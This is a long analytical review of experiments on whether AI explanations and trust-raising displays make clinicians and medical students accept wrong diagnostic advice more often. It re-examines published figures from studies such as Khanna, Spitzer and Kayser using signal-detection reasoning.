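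The title and abstract present the higher trust as a success. In a 2023 preprint of the study, the researchers reason that clinicians are more likely to follow advice from a system they trust, and that "this can result in increased adoption". That would be a benefit if clinicians were rejecting mostly good advice. This AI had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 66.2% for the clinicians without help, so the researchers had some reason to want clinicians to follow it more.

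The same group's next study found that explanations can improve diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanations too. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The researchers suggest that the result differed from the earlier one because the AI was more accurate, it displayed only the explanation it was most confident in, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image. They did not measure trust, so the study can't show that trust produced the gain. Better explanations may have helped the dermatologists see what was in the picture.

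Researchers still often try to improve clinicians' attitudes toward AI. Kim and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, used a survey of 420 physicians that closed in January 2024. Its main outcomes were the physicians' confidence and their ratings of how far an imaginary AI tool had improved care. The researchers expected that telling physicians more about the tool would raise both, but it raised neither. The tool recommended either treatment or no treatment, and the researchers did not analyze whether physicians were right to agree with it.

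### One model with and without visible tools

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent claim that trust can rise without more over-reliance, in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*. They call an AI "agentic" if it decides for itself to use tools, such as a literature search, a clinical calculator or image analysis, and displays each step. They compared OpenAI's o3 with tools on, o3 with tools off, and GPT-4o, an older model that answers without visible reasoning. They chose o3 because newer models hide the details of their tool use.

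The researchers took 315 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and a journal's image quiz. Each case had one correct answer and could not be solved without an image. The answer was a diagnosis in 158 cases, a treatment in 115 and a laboratory test in 42. Three physicians from different institutions reviewed the cases without knowing which model had produced which output. They compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3, then ranked the final answers of all three models by how willing they would be to adopt them.

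One case shows what the tools could add. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a heart rate of 194 beats per minute. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it again started with adenosine, but then searched for whether the drug was safe in asthma, found a guideline advising against it, and recommended verapamil, the correct answer.

The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 84.1% of cases and in 89.6% of treatment cases. They ranked the answer with tools first in 154 cases, the answer without tools first in 101, and GPT-4o's first in 60. Yan and colleagues found that the most common reason for the physicians' preference was that the AI had cited literature or guidelines.

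To measure over-reliance, they counted a first-place ranking as trust and anything lower as a lack of it. A separate AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each answer contained the correct one. The counts below follow from the paper's figures. (They give the version without tools 100 first places, one fewer than the paper's ranking table.)

| o3's answer and the physician's ranking | With tools | Without tools |
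|---|---|---|
| Correct, ranked first | 105 | 33 |
| Correct, not ranked first | 5 | 37 |
| Incorrect, ranked first | 49 | 67 |
| Incorrect, not ranked first | 156 | 178 |

Physicians ranked 27.4% of the incorrect answers first when o3 had no tools and 23.9% when it did. The share of correct answers that they did not rank first fell from 52.9% without tools to 4.6% with them. On the face of it, visible tool use almost eliminated under-reliance and slightly reduced over-reliance, which is what anyone trying to raise trust would want.

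However, a physician can rank an answer first without adopting it. The physicians treated no patients and did not have to choose between the AI's answer and their own. They had to put one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong. The two versions of o3 were right in 110 and 70 cases, so in at least 135 of the 315 cases neither was right. A physician who put one of them first in such a case may only have thought it the least bad of the three.

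The rule that only one answer can come first also makes physicians seem to reject correct answers more often than they do. If both versions recommend verapamil, the physician can put only one of them first, and the other counts as a correct answer that the physician distrusted. With tools, o3 was right in 110 cases and came first in 105 of them, so the version without tools could have come first in at most five of those cases. The 37 correct answers from the version without tools that missed first place could all have been in cases where both versions were right. If so, the 52.9% would not include any physician who chose a wrong answer over a right one.

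The comparison of incorrect answers has a different weakness, which is that the tools changed what o3 recommended as well as what the physicians saw. They raised its accuracy from 22.2% to 34.9%, so the two versions made errors on different cases, 205 with tools and 245 without. The errors that remained may have been easier to notice, or the physicians may have preferred the better answers and cared little about the display. Yan and colleagues also accessed one version through OpenAI's public website and the other through its programming interface. They state that this introduced no bias but report no test of it.

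Their statistical test doesn't establish a fall in over-reliance either. It adds incorrect answers ranked first to correct answers not ranked first, and compares the totals, 54 with tools and 104 without. The difference of 50 is highly significant, but 32 of it comes from the correct answers, where the ranking rule distorts the count. A similar test on the incorrect answers alone, 49 of 205 with tools against 67 of 245 without, gives a P value of about 0.4, so that difference could easily be chance.

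Of the 154 answers with tools that physicians ranked first, 49 were wrong, or nearly a third. That error rate is much lower than the two-thirds for the version without tools, but it is still high for advice that physicians said they would be most willing to adopt. The argument for raising trust also depends on the AI being better than the clinician, and o3 was right in only about a third of cases, even though it could name up to five answers. The study did not record what the physicians would have decided on their own, so it can't show how many of the 49 cases they would have got right without the AI.

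## The view that added trust carries over to wrong advice

People who doubt that hospitals should try to raise clinicians' trust in AI think anything that makes correct advice more convincing will do the same for incorrect advice, because the clinician sees the same kind of display with both. They would expect errors like those in Yan and colleagues' study of visible tool use, where nearly a third of the answers that physicians ranked first were wrong.

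In the earlier example of the emergency doctor, an AI that has read the film as pneumonia explains in two sentences why a hazy patch suggests infection. It can write an equally fluent explanation when the patient actually has heart failure, because it works from its own answer. If the doctor finds both explanations equally convincing, the correct and incorrect readings become more credible by the same amount. A doctor who keeps the same standard for accepting advice will then accept more of both. This has the same effect as lowering the acceptance threshold while leaving discrimination, or d′, unchanged.

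The argument depends on explanations for wrong advice being as convincing as explanations for right advice. But an explanation can expose an error, for example if the AI draws its box around a rib or describes a patch that isn't there. If doctors notice such flaws, explanations will lower their trust in wrong advice, or at least raise it less than their trust in right advice.

### Medical students with a fallible adviser

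*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this view. In the study, 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years each received 15 prescription cases, with five options per case and one correct answer. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the cases in the test bank. The students got 61.7% of a set of opening questions right. They knew only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%.

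About half the students saw a short explanation with the advice. In each half, some saw a single recommended answer and others saw probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. For each case, the students first divided 100% among the five options by how likely each seemed. They then predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, read it, and divided the 100% again. They earned more money when they put more on the correct option, and their final answers also earned donations for patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

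Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the average probability that students put on the correct answer. Explanations raised it by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right in about 73% of cases, the net effect was a gain of 3.3 points:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3

The results look different when they are split by whether the student's first choice was right.

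| Average probability on the correct answer | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right, all students** | **87.4%** | **93.7%** |
| AI right, student right at first | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| **AI wrong, all students** | **14.3%** | **9.4%** |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| AI wrong, student wrong at first | 4.9% | 3.6% |

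Explanations had the most effect when only the student or only the AI was right at first. They moved students about 14 points towards the correct answer when the AI was right, and about 14 points away from it when the student was right. If we treat these averages as acceptance rates, d′ was about 0.3 without explanations and 0.4 with them, while the threshold for accepting advice fell by roughly half a standard deviation. This is very close to what we would expect from the equal-persuasion argument.

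The students became more accurate overall because cases in which the AI was right and the student wrong outnumbered the reverse by about three to one, a ratio inferred from the averages. The AI was equally persuasive in both kinds of case, so its advice corrected more answers than it made wrong.

The table also shows how much the students deferred to the AI when it gave no explanation. Among those who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, only 35.7% kept their original answer. Explanations made this problem worse, but most of it would have remained without them.

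### The persuasiveness weight

To account for these results, Khanna and colleagues propose that an explanation carries a "persuasiveness weight". Suppose a student thinks drug B is 30% likely to be correct, or odds of 3 to 7, and the AI then recommends B. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four options, its recommendation should multiply those odds by about 11, leaving the student 82% sure of B. An explanation with a weight of 1.5 multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, making the student 87% sure, even if it gives no evidence about whether B is right.

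The weight is e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. Khanna and colleagues assume that q is the same on average for correct and incorrect advice. They did not measure this directly, because they did not ask anyone to rate the explanations.

Their formula also excludes the main objection to their argument, which is that a bad explanation can make a reader doubt the advice. Neither λ nor q can be negative, so the weight can't fall below 1, however bad the explanation is.

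The researchers then calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to believe the AI was to change their mind as much as the students did. For example, a student who moves from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug is behaving as if the AI were right 77% of the time. (The paper gives 85% for this example, which does not follow from its own formula.) With explanations, students behaved on average as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. Its true accuracy was 73%.

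The 79.2% is better evidence of over-reliance than the first of these gaps, 15.2 points, which the abstract highlights as a sign of it. A student who could recognise every correct recommendation would behave as if the AI were almost 100% accurate in those cases, so a high figure there can reflect good judgement. Students without explanations scored 83.9% and 75.8% on the same measures, so explanations added only 4.3 and 3.4 points. The students also knew only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so they could reasonably have assumed 76%.

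Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Students revised their beliefs more after wrong advice than after right advice, and explanations widened the difference. But wrong advice more often contradicts what a student already thinks, so a rational student who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would also revise more after wrong advice. This result therefore doesn't show that students became worse at telling them apart.

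### Probabilities did not protect the students

Khanna and colleagues found that showing the AI's uncertainty increased the harm from explanations when the AI was wrong, although they had expected it to reduce that harm. Students did 3.1 points worse with explanations if they saw a single answer, a loss that could be due to chance, and 6.6 points worse if they saw probabilities. When the AI was right, explanations helped by similar amounts, 6.6 points with a single answer and 6.0 with probabilities. Overall, explanations produced a net gain of 4.0 points with a single answer and 2.6 with probabilities.

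The researchers suggest that students treat a bare probability as weak evidence, and that adding an explanation resolves their doubt by giving them a story. This is plausible, but the difference between losses of 3.1 and 6.6 points is small enough to be due to chance.

Students who saw probabilities also did better when the AI was wrong. They put 18.2% on the correct answer without an explanation and 11.6% with one, compared with 10.4% and 7.3% for students who saw a single answer. So even with an explanation, they did slightly better than students who saw a single answer and no explanation. One reason may be that the probabilities could include a second option, which would sometimes have been correct.

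### Whether trust rose, and what the savings are worth

The experiment shows that the effect of explanations can carry over to wrong advice, but gives little sign that raised trust was the cause. In a questionnaire after the experiment, students who saw a single answer reported almost the same average trust in AI with explanations (3.94) as without them (3.93). Students who saw probabilities reported slightly lower average trust with explanations (3.73) than without them (3.82).

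The paper has another measure that it calls trust, based on students' predictions of how much more certain the advice would make them. Explanations raised this by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The measure reflects how much students expected to learn, which is only part of what Lee and See mean by trust. A hospital monitoring these students with a questionnaire would have had no warning that they were accepting more errors.

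The paper often calls its participants physicians, though they were students. Khanna and colleagues think practising doctors would probably be more susceptible because they have less time. A study described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is evidence against this. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy stayed about the same. Khanna and colleagues' students also learned the correct answer after each case. Doctors often learn it weeks later or not at all, so they have fewer chances to discover that a persuasive adviser is unreliable.

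The paper's financial estimates deserve less weight than its experiment. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining all AI advice would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and that explaining it only to less competent clinicians would be worth $2.59 billion. They multiply the gain in accuracy by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and by $11,000 per diagnostic error. For a gain of 3.3 percentage points, that calculation gives $181.5 billion, about a hundred times the published $1.82 billion.

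Correcting the arithmetic doesn't change which policy does better, because the same mistake affects both. But the calculation treats every point of probability as a share of real errors avoided and weights all errors equally. The selective policy's advantage is also uncertain, because it depends on a gain of 4.7 points (standard error 2.1) among the less competent half of the students, compared with 3.3 points (standard error 1.3) among all students.

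### Written explanations and heat maps

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested whether the form of an explanation makes a difference. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI gave only its finding for 20 of the X-rays, and added a heat map for another 20, a written explanation for another 20, and both for the remaining 20. The participants thought they were using four different AIs, but the same model made all the predictions.

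Averaged over all films, the four displays led to similar accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Some of the study's differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right. An explanation can describe real features of a film and still support the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its explanations, which the radiologists rated highly, led participants to agree. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with relatively accurate text than when it came with no explanation. Adding text to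 other kinds of wrong advice did no clear harm.

In another case, however, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. This effect would correspond to a persuasiveness weight below 1, which the formula in Khanna and colleagues' model doesn't allow.

In this study, explanations were generally much less accurate when the advice was wrong, so an attentive reader could have used that difference to spot wrong advice. Participants did this more with heat maps than with text. They were more willing to follow text even when its content was poor, which helped them when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Text can therefore be almost as persuasive for bad advice as for good advice, even when the explanations for the bad advice are worse.

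Participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on a film with a text explanation, compared with 36.0 seconds on one with no explanation, so they were not simply rushing. They may have spent the extra time reading the AI's argument instead of looking for evidence against it, but the study did not track where they looked.

Kayser and colleagues asked participants to rank the four supposed AIs and estimate their accuracy, rather than giving them a standard trust questionnaire. Almost 78% ranked the AI with text first or second. On average, participants thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. The display they liked most therefore left them more exposed to the AI's errors than the one they liked least. This is the closest link in these experiments between a favourable attitude and over-reliance, but the researchers compared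 averages across displays and did not show that the participants who most preferred text accepted the most errors.

### Boxes that seemed to help

An experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays and produced a less worrying result. A local explanation boxed the part of the film that had led to the AI's diagnosis. With a global explanation, physicians saw a typical film with the same diagnosis and read that the AI had found the two similar. Each physician read eight films, six with correct advice and two with incorrect.

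When the advice was correct, physicians with boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with example films. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example films. The 7.5-point difference was well beyond what chance would explain, but the 2.5-point difference was not.

If we assume that every physician who was wrong after incorrect advice had accepted it, d′, which measures how well physicians told correct advice from incorrect, was about 0.4 with example films and 0.7 with boxes. The threshold for accepting advice barely changed relative to incorrect advice. If the boxes had made correct and incorrect advice equally more persuasive, accuracy when the AI was wrong should have fallen from 26% to about 15%. These results look more like better discrimination than a lower threshold. But they rest on only 429 readings with incorrect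 advice, so a real rise in accepted errors could have gone undetected.

The researchers saw a risk of over-reliance in a different measure, "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly agrees with the AI and low when they quickly disagree. Boxes raised simple trust for both correct and incorrect advice. Quick agreement with correct advice may just mean that the box made the diagnosis obvious, but this can't explain quick agreement with errors.

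Despite its name, simple trust is a measure of behaviour. The physicians also rated how useful the advice was and whether they would consult the AI again, and these ratings did not differ clearly between the two kinds of explanation. As with the students in Khanna and colleagues' study, the display changed people's behaviour but had little effect on their stated opinions of the AI. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than advice alone.

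### Heat maps that failed to expose a biased AI

An older experiment, often cited as evidence that explanations mislead clinicians, supports a narrower conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make an AI's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would catch a biased AI through such a review.

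The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged why patients in written cases had respiratory failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 percentage points with them.

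The researchers also built AIs with deliberate biases. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, where a doctor would look for pneumonia. Advice from biased AIs lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, HealthDay reported, and the difference of about 2 points could have been due to chance.

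Clinicians may have missed the clue because they did not know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't expect an AI to diagnose pneumonia from a patient's age may mistake a coloured patch over the bones for a technical quirk.

The experiment therefore shows that heat maps gave clinicians little protection against wrong advice. Clinicians did no worse with the heat maps than without them, so the experiment does not show that heat maps made them more likely to accept wrong advice. It mainly measured diagnostic accuracy and did not establish whether the heat maps changed trust.

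Later research also found little benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The heat map led the surgeons to change some decisions, and 31% of those changes were for the worse. The other 69% presumably account for the small gain.

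These experiments suggest that trust added by written explanations carries over to wrong advice more than trust added by pictures. A heat map marks a spot on the patient's own film, where a clinician can look. A written explanation can use accurate premises that the clinician checks and approves, then draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that a written explanation can also let physicians understand and verify the reasons for a suggested diagnosis.

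### Explanations written to mislead

The most striking figures come from Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 questions with no explanation, with correct AI explanations or with misleading ones. The students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main hospital rotations. The researchers made the misleading explanations plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises, and matched them to the correct ones in length and format.

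According to Solan (2026) in *Study*, a news report on the trial, students' accuracy was 21% without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Students given misleading explanations chose the option the explanation promoted in 70% of their errors. Students given no explanation chose that option in 25% of theirs.

These results support the claim that a fluent explanation can lead novices to a wrong answer, but they do not fit the equal-persuasion argument well. With the error rates combined, misleading explanations raised the promoted wrong option's share of all answers from about 20% to 64%, while correct explanations raised the right option's share by only 2 points. If both kinds of explanation had been equally persuasive, the correct ones should have produced a large gain, as they did for Khanna and colleagues' students.

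One possible reason is that the misleading texts pointed more clearly to a single option, because the researchers designed them to promote one. Another is that the students knew too little to use a correct explanation. An accuracy of 21% is about what guessing would give on five-option questions.

The trial also differs from ordinary AI use because no student saw a mixture of correct and misleading explanations. Students in the misleading group saw 25 false explanations in a row, while a real AI that is usually right gives people reason to rely on it. The trial can therefore show how much bad explanations mislead novices, but not what happens when an explanation feature makes someone trust a generally good system.

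Teng and colleagues measured the students' confidence in their own answers, not their trust in the AI. On a 3-point scale, confidence averaged 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence gave them no reason to check their wrong answers.

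Other beginners had similar difficulty in a study that used no deliberately misleading explanations. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students who had not yet begun clinical rotations did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence from an AI. They gained most from the AI when their own diagnoses were weakest.

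### When the extra errors might be worth accepting

Someone who accepts all of this evidence could still want hospitals to use explanations. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the weighted gain from correct advice was 4.6 points and the weighted loss from incorrect advice was 1.3. On those figures, a hospital that refused explanations because they increase over-reliance would lose more correct prescriptions than it protected. Explanations would remain worthwhile as long as an extra error did less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a missed piece of correct advice. They would also raise accuracy with a much weaker AI, provided it was right more than about 44% of the time.

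This reply assumes that the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong helps when the AI is right and the clinician is wrong, and harms when the reverse is true. The difference between how often these two situations arise is exactly the difference between the AI's accuracy and the clinician's. Judging from the published averages, the students' first choices were right in only about 53% of cases, while the AI was right in 73%, so the explanations could help in about 20 percentage points more cases than they could harm. The gains and losses would cancel out for a specialist as accurate as the AI, and the same explanations would make a more accurate specialist worse on balance.

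Khanna and colleagues' own figures support this view. Explanations produced an estimated net loss of 2.0 points among the quarter of students whose initial answers were most accurate, but gains of 2.7 and 5.1 points in the two least accurate quarters. These comparisons were exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The gain also has to be large enough to appear outside this experiment. Kayser and colleagues found no overall difference in accuracy with or without written explanations, and Teng and colleagues found no significant benefit from correct explanations. In settings like those, there may be no gain to offset the extra errors.

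As in the earlier example of clustered errors, an average can hide harm to some patients. With a biased AI like the one Jabbour and colleagues used, persuasive explanations could raise a hospital's overall accuracy while harming patients over 80 who do not have pneumonia.

Some errors are also harder to correct than others. Khanna and colleagues calculated how concentrated each student's final probabilities were, on a scale from 0.2 for an even split to 1 for complete certainty. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised this concentration from 0.84 to 0.89. Errors held with more certainty may be harder to catch, as with the confident wrong diagnoses in the RaDaR trial, and that would shrink the 3.5-fold margin.

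Finally, the reply compares explanations with no explanations, but a hospital could choose a different display. In Kayser and colleagues' study, adding a heat map to text made participants 7.3 points more accurate when the advice was wrong. If a hospital can get most of the benefit of an explanation with fewer of the added errors, a net gain is not enough reason to accept those errors.

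## The view that good design raises reliance only where it is deserved

Some researchers accept that a fluent explanation can make a wrong diagnosis as convincing as a right one, as it did for the students in Khanna and colleagues' study, but they attribute this to the kind of explanation. They think a display that makes advice easier to check can raise acceptance of correct advice without raising acceptance of errors. For example, the emergency doctor who sees haze well beyond the AI's box has a reason to reject its diagnosis. In signal detection terms, such a display improves discrimination instead of lowering the acceptance threshold.

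### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI answers only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

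When advice is easy to check, even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful. In another of their examples, a person sorting images into 1,000 categories is right 80% of the time alone, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell from the explanation whether the AI is right, they accept all of its correct advice and none of its errors. By the formula used earlier, their accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Explanations that were equally persuasive for right and wrong advice would make this person much less accurate.

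A diagnosis is usually harder to check than a route through a maze, and Fok and Weld include medicine among the fields where the usual explanations don't let people verify an AI's answer. This is partly because an AI can give a credible explanation for a wrong answer. For example, it may diagnose pneumonia from a hazy patch that really is on the X-ray but was caused by heart failure. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason, so a doctor who spots a bad explanation still has to read the X-ray from scratch.

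Diagnosis also involves comparing possibilities. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing a person the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the person would also need to see the routes to the other two. Similarly, a doctor can't judge from reasons for pneumonia how well heart failure would fit.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments on AI explanations. In five of them, people with explanations clearly did better than both people alone and the AI alone, and Fok and Weld judged that all five explanations let people check the AI's answer. Those five comparisons used mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. The only clinical task on the list, treating sepsis, was among the 21 clear failures. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known,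 so the pattern is weaker evidence for their theory. Beating the AI is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could help clinicians reject errors without making them better than the AI.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a related theory that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits, and accept it unchecked when checking takes too much effort. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online tried to pick the true exit from four in a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%.

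On small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's route made no clear difference to how often people accepted its wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, the drawn route reduced this over-reliance. Routes that people had to trace onto the maze themselves from words, such as "left, up, right, up", helped less. Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

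In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand. So at least in mazes, an explanation can be both more popular and safer. The researchers had tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was, so the experiments show that easier checking can reduce over-reliance but not that higher trust reduced it. They also made every wrong route pass through a wall, while a wrong explanation of an X-ray may contain no such visible flaw.

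### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The strongest clinical evidence for this view comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

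A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: an answer with little or no explanation, a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those given a bare answer, though this interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Neither the bare answer nor the list clearly improved accuracy compared with having no AI.

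Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI support a narrower conclusion. The paper reports these rates separately for correct and incorrect explanations, and the table combines them where the published figures allow.

| | Bare answer | Step-by-step | List of five |
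|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 80% | 65% (first diagnosis listed) |
| Correct diagnosis followed | 89% | 92% | 75–88% |
| Incorrect diagnosis followed | 28% | 30% | 63–80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |

Radiologists did not catch the AI's errors more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only an answer. They followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses with the reasoning and 28% without it. Their d′ was about 1.9 with the reasoning and 1.8 without it, a difference too small to show better discrimination.

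The gain came from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. They accepted a correct diagnosis in 73.9% of all decisions with step-by-step explanations and in 66.7% with bare answers. This 7.2-point difference equals the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Part of this difference arose because the AI did better. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained its reasoning step by step, and in 15 when it gave only an answer. At the answer-only group's acceptance rate, one more correct case adds 4.4 points to the share of cases in which radiologists accepted correct advice. The other 2.8 points reflect greater willingness to accept it. The extra case probably raised accuracy by less than 4.4 points, because some radiologists would have solved it even with wrong advice.

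Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning was still associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis, compared with the bare answer. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained. Radiologists with AI diagnosed these correctly 90% to 96% of the time, so the AI was probably right in nearly all of them. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether radiologists catch the AI's errors.

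These results are still better than we would expect from the equal-persuasion argument. The explanations were long and detailed but did not produce a large rise in accepted errors. A moderate rise remains possible, because the comparison rests on about 210 decisions in which the AI was wrong, across four or five cases per format. On these figures, step-by-step reasoning may slightly reduce under-reliance while leaving over-reliance roughly unchanged.

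The list of five had the worst results, although it looks like the most careful format because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Radiologists with the list followed the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, and their d′ was at most about 0.8. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete and discourage a search for others. Their finding also complicates Fok and Weld's prediction about the maze with three exits, because people can compare the lengths of three routes, but a short argument for each of five diagnoses may not let a doctor compare them. Radiologists found the list about as helpful as the other formats, despite its worse results.

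### Similar images and cited sources

Another approach gives clinicians confirmed cases to compare with their own patient's. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis beside four chest X-rays on which other physicians had confirmed the same diagnosis. If the AI diagnosed a collapsed lung, the physician could judge whether the new X-ray resembled four that showed one.

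The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 films. They read three with no AI, three with only an AI diagnosis, three with a heat map and three with the matching images. The researchers chose the films so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Bare diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Heat map | 65% | 25% |
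| Matching images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report that physicians had an "overall accuracy" of 70% with the matching images, but that figure covers only the films that the AI read correctly. Weighting the results for correctly and incorrectly read films gives an overall accuracy of about 55%, compared with 52% for a bare diagnosis, a difference well within chance.

Even if the gain is real, it comes entirely from films where the AI was right. Matching images did not help physicians when the AI was wrong, perhaps because all four pictures illustrated the AI's own diagnosis. To check whether a film fits heart failure better than pneumonia, a doctor would need pictures of both. The physicians also did badly without any AI on the films it got wrong, so those who accepted an error would often have been wrong anyway. Accuracy alone therefore can't show how many of the AI's errors they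 accepted.

The matching images looked most promising when physicians had little confidence in their answers. About 30% of those answers were right with matching images, compared with 15% with a diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's advice, so the three groups of low-confidence answers may not have been comparable.

An Oxford study used a similar kind of explanation and also measured trust. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, which clinicians don't normally do by eye. They worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the scan to scans of known age.

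The AI's estimate cut the participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. The explanation reduced it to 14.3, which was not a significant improvement. Their confidence in their own answers rose slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Their trust in the AI did not rise; average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, a change that could be due to chance.

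The explanations had no significant effect on reliance either. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if clinicians relied on the AI when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them. Participants varied widely, however. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The researchers found no prior characteristic, such as experience, that predicted who would benefit, but with only ten participants, they could have missed all but the largest effects.

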